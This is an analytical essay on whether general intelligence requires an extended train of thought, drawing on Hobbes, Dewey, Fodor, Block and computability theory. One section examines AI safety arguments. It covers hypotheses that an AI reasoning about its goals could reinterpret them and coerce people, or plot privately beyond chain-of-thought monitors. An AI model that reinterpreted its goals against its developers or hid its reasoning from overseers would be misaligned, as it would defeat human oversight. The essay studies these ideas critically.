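# Does General Intelligence Require the Capacity to Follow an Extended Train of Thought?

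## What the premise says

A person can recognise a friend's face at a glance without being able to explain how. Working out a mathematical proof over an afternoon takes dozens of steps, most of which depend on others. The person may use a result an hour after proving it, or find a mistake that undoes several hours of work. Both tasks take intelligence, but only the proof takes an extended train of thought.

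Some arguments about advanced artificial intelligence rest on the premise that general intelligence requires the capacity to follow an extended train of thought. General intelligence is, roughly, intelligence that carries over from one sort of problem to another, unlike a chess program's. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is general intelligence in a machine. Nobody has proved the premise, though it seems obvious. Philosophy, the theory of computation, psychology and the behaviour of current AI systems all bear on it, but not always on the same claim, because nearly every word in the premise has more than one sense.

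### Trains of thought

A train of thought is a sequence of mental or computational steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Thomas Hobbes devoted a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) to them, *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*, and divided them into unguided and regulated trains. In an unguided train, no desire governs what comes next, and the thoughts wander as they do in a dream. In a regulated train, a person wants something, thinks of a means that has produced something similar before, then of a means to that means, and so on until they reach something already within their power. This is planning backwards from a goal, and each step depends on the one before it.

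Even a wandering train of thought has some order. Hobbes recalls that during a conversation about the English civil war, somebody asked what a Roman penny was worth. Hobbes could reconstruct the path to that question. The war brought to mind the handing over of the king to his enemies, which led to the handing over of Christ, then to the thirty pence paid for the betrayal, and then to the coin. Each thought called up the next, but it is harder to say that each *used* the one before it, as a proof uses an earlier result.

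The American philosopher John Dewey (1910), in *How We Think*, made that difference the mark of reflection. For Dewey, reflection is more than a succession of ideas, because each idea must determine the next as its proper outcome and depend on the ones before: "Each term leaves a deposit which is utilized in the next term." The premise concerns trains of thought in this sense, which can be very short. In one of Dewey's examples, a walker notices that the air has cooled, thinks of rain, looks up, sees a dark cloud and walks faster. Hardly anyone would deny that a general intelligence must manage that much, so the premise is open to dispute mainly because of the word "extended".

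### Extended and self-directed

An extended train of thought has many steps that depend on earlier ones. The relevant measure is serial depth, the minimum number of steps that must come one after another, however many workers share the job. This is different from how long the job takes. Hobbes's chain from the war to the penny had several links, yet he says it went by "in a moment of time". Testing a thousand light bulbs one by one may take a person a day, but no bulb's result depends on another's, so a thousand people could test them all at once.

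The word "least" matters because a particular mind may take more steps than the problem requires. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, compares a bee, which crosses a field attending to one flower at a time, with a human, whose visual system takes in the whole field and picks out the red flowers in a fraction of a second. The bee's search takes many steps even though the problem's serial depth is small. Some tasks that seem to need long thought may therefore only need more parallel machinery, so a defender of the premise has to find tasks on which no amount of such machinery would help. The premise also leaves the number of steps unspecified, and it is much easier to believe if the number is ten than if it is ten thousand.

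To "follow" a train of thought can mean being led along it or keeping to it unaided. A pupil whose tutor supplies every next question may get through a long proof and still be lost without the tutor. A self-directed thinker chooses the next step, notices when the thinking has strayed and decides when to stop, without prompting. In Hobbes's account, people notice that they have strayed because the end they desire keeps coming back to mind and returns their thoughts to the path. For Dewey, the problem to be solved plays this role. A traveller looking for the most beautiful road will test each suggestion differently from one who only wants to reach a certain city, and without a problem to solve, suggestions flow on at random. Both writers treat self-direction as what regulates the train of thought. But the tutored pupil shows that someone can get through a long train of thought without directing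 it, so evidence of one ability is not automatically evidence of the other.

### Four kinds of definition of general intelligence

Whether the premise is a discovery or trivially true depends a good deal on how general intelligence is defined. One family of definitions, usually traced to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 work, defines it only by success across many environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), where general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't mention steps, so a system that went straight to the right action every time would qualify as fully as one that reasoned its way there. The premise therefore remains open, and depends on whether some of those goals and environments are beyond any system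 that cannot think at length.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) emphasizes efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Chollet's complaint that AI research swings between two ideas of intelligence: success at particular tasks, which a program can achieve by excelling at chess and failing at everything else, and flexibility across tasks. They connect the second idea with fluid intelligence, the measured ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. This definition also leaves the premise open, though it slightly favors it, because a system that meets a new problem has no stored answer and must work something out. The definition does not specify how many dependent steps that takes.

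Psychologists offer a third route, through the profile of abilities that human tests measure. The dominant framework is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted it to machines. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score a system on ten components worth 10% each, so that only 100% counts as AGI. Two of the components come close to the premise:

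- On-the-spot reasoning covers deduction, induction and planning, among other things; *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) maps it to fluid reasoning in the human framework.
- Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. One of its tests gives a short list of digits and asks for the list as it stands after a sequence of operations.

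A system that could not build one step on another would presumably lose marks on both and so fall short of AGI. To that extent, the definition makes a weak form of the premise true by stipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a 2023 language model, zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning but 27% overall. They gave GPT-5, from 2025, seven out of ten for it and 57% overall. But handling a short list of digits is much less demanding than working through a proof that takes an afternoon, and none of the ten components is the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning. The definition also does not address self-direction. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that the definition does not specify whether performance under prompting is enough.

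The last group of definitions describes intelligence by its inner process, and these can settle whether the premise is true. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether anyone can predict what an AI will do, take deliberation to be an essential feature of intelligence. By deliberation they mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons, and they hold that a thinker has to go through the steps to learn the result. If deliberating on hard questions takes many dependent steps, the premise follows almost directly. In the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, its author calls general intelligence "a Turing-complete system for manipulating some specific representations". Given enough time and memory, a Turing-complete system can in principle run any computation that any computer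 can, whatever its serial depth. This definition therefore implies that a train of thought can be extended, but not that it is self-directed.

Winning the argument by defining intelligence by its inner process establishes very little. A machine without that process might still outperform people at every task. It would not be generally intelligent under these definitions, but it would matter just as much. Anyone who defines intelligence this way therefore also needs to argue that the machines people worry about will be intelligent in that sense. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their view of deliberation as how things seem to them, and *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter follow-up by one of them, concedes that the argument they built on that view was based on intuition and inessential to their main point.

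Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to an assumption behind much of this discussion, that minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Any such scale needs a list of task types and a weight for each, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to choose them. A system's score under one model of intelligence will differ greatly from its score under some other, about equally plausible model. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, without ever being humanlike overall. If they are right, there may be no point at which a system becomes generally intelligent, and so no single answer to what general intelligence requires. The premise would then have to be narrowed to a claim about particular ranges of goals.

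*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, answers yes. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, but humans have designed machines that carry them faster than falcons and deeper than whales. This difference in versatility is real, and a theory of intelligence should explain it, but it does not establish a single scale of intelligence. Someone can accept that people are vastly more versatile than falcons and still not know how to rank a person against a system that writes good software but cannot count the chairs in a photograph.

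### Three readings of "requires"

On the conceptual reading, the capacity for extended thought is part of what "general intelligence" means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. A single coherent description of something generally intelligent that lacks this capacity would refute the claim, even if nobody could build it. Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds a conversation by looking up stored replies, is a well-known candidate for such a counterexample.

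The practical reading is that any generally intelligent system someone could actually build would have the capacity to follow an extended train of thought. A working, generally intelligent machine without that capacity, or a convincing design for one, would count against this reading, but a lookup table too large to fit in the universe would not.

On the human reading, the premise applies only to human minds and means that people's general intelligence depends on their ability to sustain a train of thought. A dissociation, a case in which one ability is missing while another remains, would refute it. Here, that would be a person who cannot hold many steps together but is still generally intelligent by any fair test.

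A real person who had general intelligence but could not follow an extended train of thought would refute all three readings, since whatever exists is both conceivable and physically possible. But even if every human being turned out to need extended thought, a machine might still do without it. This is a problem for arguments about AI, which need at least the practical reading, because Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences in the first place. That view looks too strict to be useful, since, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment, but it is a fair warning against assuming that what is true of humans is true of machines. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum face the same difficulty when they ask which features of human minds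 belong to minds in general. They count having goals as general and thinking mainly in three-dimensional space as merely human. They find it hard to classify limits on a mind's ability to predict the outcome of its own deliberation, though they lean towards a limit that holds for every reasoner.

### What the capacity is not

The premise is about what a mind is able to do, not what it is doing at a given moment. A sleeping mathematician is therefore not a counterexample, and neither is someone who gets through a whole week on habit, because both still have the capacity to follow an extended train of thought.

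The definition also does not include consciousness or inner speech. Antikythera suggests that people are conscious of slow, stepwise thinking because they have to use its intermediate results in further thought. That may be true, but a pocket calculator doing long division also uses each result in the next step, and few people suppose that it feels anything. Hobbes called his trains of thought "mental discourse" to distinguish them from discourse in words, and he thought that animals share with people the kind that works back from a wanted effect to its causes.

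Having long-term goals is different from following a long train of thought. A regulated train needs a goal, but only for as long as the train lasts. Someone can save for a house for ten years while thinking about it for a few minutes a month, and someone with no long-term goal can spend an afternoon on a proof. Completing long tasks is also different from following a long train of thought. Researchers often describe AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. A task that takes a person eight hours may be one long argument or four hundred short, unrelated chores, and the time horizon alone does not distinguish them.

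Experimenters can control whether a language model uses its capacity to follow an extended train of thought, which lets them separate having the capacity from using it. One run of the model's network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model adds the token to the text and runs again on the longer text. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps a single pass can perform. A chain of thought gets around this limit because the model writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back before it answers, so later passes can use what earlier passes worked out. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to produce a useful chain of thought by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. According to Antikythera, when researchers gave language models puzzles designed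 to expose human biases, the models made much the same mistakes as hurried people if they had to answer at once, but avoided many of them if they could reason in steps first. The two conditions can use the same network and differ only in how much room the model has to reason.

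## Arguments about AI safety that depend on the premise

Writers on AI safety have used the premise, or something close to it, to reach very different conclusions. Some argue that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of a general intelligence, or that good behaviour in current systems is weak evidence of how future ones will behave. Others are hopeful because, if difficult thinking has to go through long written chains, people can read those chains.

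The premise has long been present in the field. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposes that a mind has five levels. From bottom to top, they are: code (neurons, in a brain), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, in which the mind uses a sequence of thoughts to work towards solving a problem. On this theory, a system that cannot deliberate lacks the top level of general intelligence. But a theory of how one kind of mind is organised does not show that every mind must be organised that way.

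### Unpredictability

The argument that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general intelligence goes like this:

1. A general intelligence can follow any train of thought, however long.
2. A system that can do this is computationally universal, or Turing-complete.
3. No general method can predict what universal systems will do.
4. Nobody can guarantee that a system is safe without predicting some of what it will do.
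5. So nobody can guarantee that a general intelligence is safe.

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence* defends most of this, but it never mentions trains of thought and cites no human abilities. It leaves open whether a system could be flexible enough to be generally intelligent and still constrained enough for its creators to predict. In the longer article it is based on, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a highly evolved intelligence could plausibly simulate any Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), at least if it could store data in its surroundings, but they don't claim to have proved this.

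The human evidence comes from *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, by Thane Ruthenis. He argues that people can model any mathematical object. When a system has too many parts to keep in mind, they group the parts into larger units, such as treating a mass of traders as a market, and they can model still more with pen and paper. He infers that human thought is universal, and he thinks any general intelligence must be universal too, because an agent never knows what sort of system it will have to understand next.

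This evidence falls well short of universality, which allows no upper limit on the number of steps. Someone who works through a proof of ten thousand steps has followed an extended train of thought by any reasonable standard, but has not shown that they could follow a trillion. Ruthenis treats such limits as merely quantitative. That is fair if the question is what people could do with endless time and paper, but no mind that anyone builds will have either. The argument therefore needs a much stronger premise, with no limit on length. But it does not need self-direction, because a clerk who moves symbols according to written rules, without knowing what the symbols mean, can carry out any computation if the paper never runs out.

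#### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The claim that no general method predicts universal systems comes from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but can never show that it runs forever. The halting problem is to write one checker that correctly reports, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.

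Turing proved that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or loop forever. If somebody had written such a checker, somebody else could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would loop forever, so the checker would be wrong about this program either way.

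Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines. Safety is a matter of behaviour, so the theorem applies. For any program, one could build an AI that first runs it and then harms people only if the program stops. A method that could always determine whether such an AI was safe could also determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum credit this application to a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues.

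The mathematics is sound, but it concerns methods that must work for every program, and an engineer only needs to know about one program. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves point out, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet people still build reliable calculators. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* answers that the burden of proof has shifted, and that anyone who wants to guarantee a system's safety must now show, at least, that the system will not run arbitrary Turing machines while it works.

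That requirement is stronger than necessary. The system may run any computation, as long as its harmful behaviour does not depend on the outcome. For example, engineers can design a web browser to run whatever programs a website sends it without letting any of them read the files on the user's disk. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this weaker requirement to a reply to Alfonseca by Jaime Sevilla and John Burden.

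#### Finite machines and machines that change

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state that a given computer can reach. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to answer this objection. He defines a genuine AGI as Turing-complete and capable of open-ended self-modification, which makes the strong form of the premise part of the definition. He accepts that exhaustive search could check one fixed, finite system, though in the worst case the search would be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has around 10^44 positions by his estimate.

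Gumbau Mezquita's main reply uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can decide for every statement whether it holds in all finite structures. It follows that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. He thinks an AGI needs such a certificate because it might modify itself into any of these configurations. But a machine that rewrites its code within a fixed memory is still a single finite machine, and each new version of the code is a state of that memory. His reply therefore works only for systems that can keep acquiring hardware without limit.

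He also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next change will preserve its safety. From this he concludes that a lasting certificate of safety is only possible for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because a particular system can be proved safe even if no algorithm can decide the question for every system. For example, a rule of self-modification could add one to whatever number a program prints, and a program could count as safe if it always prints a number and never prints 7. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will keep it safe. A program that prints 6 becomes unsafe at the next change. But a program that prints 10 will keep changing forever, printing 11, then 12, then 13,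 and it is easy to prove that it will never print 7.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and recommend building models out of parts that engineers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L possible inputs. A network that runs in a loop until it produces a stop signal, as language models and agents do, may never finish unless a step counter forces it to stop. Once it has stopped, a second program, which they call the judge, can inspect each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless one. Whoever writes the judge must still state in code what counts as harm, a problem the paper sets aside.

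The premise matters most for the step counter, because the counter limits how long a train of thought can be. If general intelligence required trains of thought of unlimited length, the counter would achieve safety by preventing general intelligence. If long but limited trains of thought are enough, engineers could set the limit high, and the only drawback would be that the system is harder to check. That drawback could still be severe. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 as a manageable size for the check, whereas a computer with one megabit of memory has around 2^1,000,000 possible states.

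#### Predicting one's own deliberation

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another argument, which relies on deliberation instead of universality:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a simple procedure could predict that a system would stay safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself, and would then know the result of its deliberation in advance.
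3. So no such procedure exists.

But it is possible to know that a result will fall within certain limits without knowing the result itself. Before thinking about her next move, a chess player can be certain that it will be legal without knowing which move it will be. A safety check only needs to establish limits of this kind. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that people often predict their own decisions with high confidence, such as that they won't have ice cream with dinner. The argument therefore rules out certainty at most. Some commenters on *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* were unmoved by that conclusion, and one had long since given up on guarantees of safety.

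The claim that safety requires some prediction is better supported, and it does not depend on the premise. Even giving a system good goals and letting it choose the means seems to require prediction. If its goals are just its tendencies to act, knowing them means knowing roughly what it will do. If it learned its goals in training, developers have to find out what it learned, either by running it or by predicting it in some other way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the remaining option, writing goals directly into the system, a technological fantasy.

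### Reasoning about goals

A system that can reason at length could turn that reasoning on itself. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines a helpful, well-behaved successor to current language models that can carry out long projects. His argument is roughly this:

1. To finish a long project, a system must often ask why it is doing something, moving from a subgoal to the goal it serves.
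2. Nothing clearly prevents it from asking the same question about the user's request, and then about its habit of following requests.
3. Its highest goals are imprecise, because they exist only as patterns in a trained network, so it has a reason to clarify them.
4. The clarified goals may differ from what its developers intended.
5. If the system has a memory, one such conclusion can affect everything it does afterwards.

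If developers have trained the system to be helpful, harmless and honest, it might conclude that harmlessness matters most and that people must be forced to be safe. It might also consider how its values would apply if it ran the world, a situation nothing like those in its training. Developers can train a model to stay on task, but Herd thinks the effect of this training will be only strong enough to stop the model from changing goals during training. A stronger tendency to reinterpret its goals could later overcome that effect.

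A commenter objects that reasoning about a goal need not change it. People can understand why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. The commenter thinks developers have shaped language models to follow instructions at least as thoroughly, and so doubts that a model could reason its way out of following them.

This is a good objection to the idea that a system would abandon its goals, but a weaker one to the idea that it would reinterpret them. "Be helpful" needs more interpretation than thirst does, and the commenter accepts that a model might find a creative way to misinterpret its instructions. Herd also argues that human values survive reflection partly because brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward keep working while people think. If language models have nothing similar, the comparison with thirst is less reassuring than it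 seems.

When Herd wrote, there was very little evidence either way, and he found no experiment that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals. He held one long conversation about this with Claude Opus 4.1, a language model made by Anthropic. The model could produce many of his arguments but needed a lot of prodding to go into depth. He also cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier Claude model, in which about 13% of interactions drifted into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state within 50 turns, even when the model had a specific task. Those tests show that a model's behaviour can change over a long exchange, but not that reasoning about goals causes the change.

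The argument also depends less on long trains of thought than it first appears to. A system limited to ten dependent steps could still think, "Why am I doing this? Because the user asked. Why do I do what users ask?", provided that it chose the questions itself. Self-direction therefore matters more here than length, although a longer train of thought would let the system consider more unfamiliar situations and work out more of the consequences. Even a system that can ask such questions may never do so.

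### Whether current behaviour is evidence

Ruthenis uses the premise to dismiss a source of reassurance. Many people had noticed that language models seemed cooperative, with no sign of secret plans. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he accepted the observation and drew the opposite lesson from it:

1. The systems worth fearing can plot as people do. They work out privately what their actions would bring about, and search for the ones that serve their goals.
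2. Any general intelligence can do this.
3. Current language models cannot.
4. So current language models are not general intelligences, and their good behaviour tells us little about systems that are.

He says that studying language models to learn how to align an AGI is like studying gorilla neurology to learn how to win moral arguments with humans. He also warns that if the same limits make current models both safe and less capable than people, developers who remove those limits to improve performance will remove the safety too, perhaps without noticing.

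Language models belong in a different class from general intelligences only if there is a fairly sharp line between the two. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that a system either is generally intelligent or isn't, just as it either is Turing-complete or isn't. But he also says that a weak general intelligence would behave mostly like a system that wasn't one, and that outside observers would have great difficulty telling them apart. The essay *general intelligence is not that definite* expresses doubt that anyone could draw such a line on principle, because thinkers keep acquiring new structures for thinking and no point in that process stands out as the start of general intelligence. If generality comes in degrees, evidence from a partly general system should count to some extent.

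The most important reply in the comments under the 2023 post is that a language model might be unable to plan within a single forward pass but still able to plan in its chain of thought. An agent built on such a model could be very powerful without being able to plot in private. The commenter who raised this put the probability that AI could automate research and development with such weak forward passes at around 15%. Another thought it far more likely, because networks that process text in parallel are efficient to train, and written steps make up for the limits on what they can do in one pass. This commenter could imagine people who do nearly all their conscious thinking in inner speech and would make excellent researchers, but would be terrible at scheming without it.

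Ruthenis answered that the idea of a system that could automate all research but not reason about consequences is incoherent. This missed the point, as the commenter explained, because the agent as a whole would reason about consequences perfectly well, but in writing. In the same answer, Ruthenis allowed that language models reasoning in writing might conceivably be transformative, but he expected that making them generally intelligent this way would take so much computing power that a new kind of network would reach AGI first. He based this on some reasoning he chose not to publish and on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop. He also conceded that his title might have overstated the case.

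Developers then took the route that Ruthenis had thought too expensive. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and by 2025 Herd expected developers to train the next agents on long chains of thought and long strings of actions. Ruthenis's forecast has therefore held up poorly, but his warning is still relevant. He worried that someone would make a small change to a language model that removed a limit on its abilities, and then go on treating it as equally safe. Training a model to reason at length is such a change, so the good behaviour of a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about how a reasoning model will behave. However, his argument no longer justifies ignoring evidence from current AI systems in general, because reasoning models plan over many steps, at least in writing, which makes their behaviour much more relevant to the systems he was worried about.

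### Reading the reasoning

If models must write out their long reasoning, that could also make them safer. Tomek Korbak and others made the case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025):

1. Some tasks, including some harmful ones, need an extended train of thought.
2. A single forward pass is too short for these tasks, so a language model has to write out a chain of thought.
3. People, or other programs, can read what it writes.
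4. So they can notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

This argument is appealing because people could see why a system was about to act, as well as what it did. Herd describes several ways to use this. For example, a separate copy of the model could review each plan before the system acts in the outside world, and spend more effort on the more important decisions. One commenter on Ruthenis's 2023 post argued that if models could not reason about consequences silently, most of the usual fears about misaligned AI would not apply.

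The argument depends on whether the harmful tasks require extended thought, not on whether general intelligence does. Planning a long deception might require it, whereas insulting someone doesn't. The argument also depends on how many steps a particular network can take before it has to write something readable, which researchers call its opaque serial depth.

### If the premise is false

If a system could be generally intelligent without being able to follow an extended train of thought, the first step of the argument from unpredictability would fail. Engineers could then limit the length of a system's reasoning, as Melo and colleagues propose, without giving up generality. The theorems would still apply to universal systems, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a result that language models with an external memory are already universal.

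If the premise were false, the argument about goals would be weakened much less. It could no longer rely on the claim that every general intelligence will be able to reflect on its goals at length, but developers are building systems that reason at length anyway, and a system needs only a few steps of reasoning to reach the troubling questions.

Ruthenis's argument would be weakened most if the premise were false. A system that responded well to every situation immediately, without planning, might then be generally intelligent, and if it were, its good behaviour would be direct evidence about how a general intelligence behaves.

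All of this would be good news for safety, but the hopeful argument, that people can spot danger by reading a system's written reasoning, would be weaker too. A system that could do something dangerous without a long train of thought would not need to write anything down first, so there might be nothing to read.

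## Whether thinking in steps is part of what intelligence means

If the conceptual reading is right, the premise is true by definition and no experiment is needed to settle it. Two well-known arguments in the philosophy of mind come close to supporting this reading, one about how thoughts lead to other thoughts and one about a machine with an enormous memory. Neither was meant to show that intelligence requires *long* trains of thought.

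### Fodor on thoughts that preserve truth

When people reason from a true thought, the thoughts they reach are very often true as well. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor called this "the most important fact we know about minds", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, and argued that a theory of mind has to explain it. This is difficult because, on his view, thoughts are physical events in the brain, and it is not obvious why physical causes should lead from truths to other truths.

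Fodor's explanation came from Alan Turing's work on computation. A machine can follow the rule "given 'if P then Q' and 'P', write down 'Q'" by checking only the shapes of the symbols, not what they mean, yet the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. Suppose someone believes that if John ran, then Mary swam, and then learns that John ran. On Fodor's theory, the person holds these beliefs as something like sentences in an internal language, and the form of the sentences causes the brain to produce a third one, that Mary swam. Thinking, on this theory, is a chain of such events (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

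Fodor thought that the older theory of association, on which one thought calls up another because the two have occurred together before, had no comparable explanation. Hobbes's example of a train of thought that runs from the English civil war to the value of a Roman penny shows the problem. Each thought leads naturally enough to the next but is not a reason to believe it.

This is a good argument that thinking in steps is central to human minds, but a poor one that it is part of what "intelligence" means. Fodor was describing minds, not defining a word. He also left the question of which mental states a mature psychology needs to empirical research, not to reflection on everyday concepts.

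The argument also doesn't establish anything about length. The inference about John and Mary takes one step. The same rule can be applied repeatedly to its own results, so a mind built as Fodor describes could in principle continue for as long as its memory allowed. But a mind could also have the rule and lose track after three steps. Fodor did hold that there is no upper limit on the number of different thoughts a person can have, a feature he called productivity. But a person might be able to form any of a billion thoughts without being able to connect ten of them in sequence.

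### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block rejected the idea that being intelligent is just behaving intelligently. The best-known version of that idea comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Before arguing against the idea, Block improved it by defining intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He used the word "capacity" because a paralysed person who cannot reply and a clever person who pretends to be stupid are both still intelligent.

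He then described a machine that meets the definition. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which at least one side makes sense throughout. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge answers, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. A tidier version stores the conversations as a tree, where each remark from the judge selects a branch with a single stored reply.

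Block concludes that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He calls the general lesson *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible situation while only one was intelligent. He thinks the lesson extends beyond typed conversation. A robot's cameras could deliver only a finite number of different image sequences in a given time, so in principle programmers could store a response to each of those too.

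The machine is a possible counterexample to the conceptual reading. If it is intelligent, and if looking up replies is not extended thought, then something can be intelligent without extended thought, and the reading is false. Block's verdict that the machine is not intelligent rules out this counterexample, but it does not show that there are no others.

#### What the machine lacks

The machine answers the hardest question by looking something up, so it is tempting to say that it lacks intelligence because it takes too few steps. Block doesn't say this, and it would be a poor diagnosis. Suppose the judge and the machine use 10,000 different words and the conversation runs to 100 words. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so a complete table needs 10,000^100, or 10^400, entries. If the entries are in alphabetical order, a computer can find the right one by checking the middle of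 the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. This takes about 1,330 comparisons, each of which depends on the result of the one before. By a bare count of dependent steps, that is longer than most human arguments, but it makes the machine no cleverer. (With enough parallel hardware, the machine could compare all the entries at once and take far fewer steps, which wouldn't make it cleverer either.)

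Block's own explanation is that the machine's processing lacks "richness", which he thinks may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits he cannot say much more, but argues that he doesn't have to. If a definition of life counts paper clips as alive, people can see that it is wrong without having a better one.

Another of Block's examples counts even more directly against the idea that intelligence is a matter of having enough steps. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. The calculation proceeds moment by moment, so it involves an immense number of dependent steps. Block thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent, because it only works out where the particles go, even while the person is doing philosophy. He concedes that his argument is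 incomplete, and many people will find this example less convincing than the one about stored conversations. But anyone who accepts his verdicts on both examples has to accept that neither a short calculation nor a long one is enough for intelligence.

Whether intelligence needs a long train of thought is a separate question, which Block's argument leaves open. He claims only that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, without claiming that any particular kind is required. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make enjoyable films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says that refusing to call them intelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". If some of those Martians reached their conclusions in very few steps, his argument would not show that they lacked intelligence.

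#### The behaviourist's replies

A behaviourist could accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block answers with the story of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once people learn how he does it, they stop admiring his chess. Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a performance can be misleading.

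This reply is convincing but incomplete, because people also stop admiring the man when they realise he would be helpless against a single opponent, which is a fact about his behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, an article criticising Block, similarly attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If there is always some behavioural difference, Block has not found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence.

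One obvious weakness of this kind is that the machine has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block replies that a person can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. The machine also has to stop when its stored conversations run out, but people die too, and nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. If the behaviourist answers that people *would* be able to continue with unlimited memory and no boredom, that answer appeals to inner mechanisms, as Block wanted.

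A more radical reply is to accept that the machine is intelligent. Even then, it is a counterexample to the conceptual reading only for someone who thinks behaviour is enough for intelligence but not for thought. The machine types out a long proof when asked, so someone who judges intelligence purely by behaviour might well judge thinking the same way and conclude that the machine also has the capacity for extended thought. Block himself remarks that there is something odd about being a behaviourist about intelligence but not about beliefs and desires.

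#### The size of the table

The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so nobody could ever build a table with 10^400 entries. Even without the nonsense, the table would be too large, because if only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 conversations. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 100 words, the tree has about 10^200 branches, which is still far too many to build. Block's own estimate is 10^1500, for an hour of conversation made up of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 possibilities.

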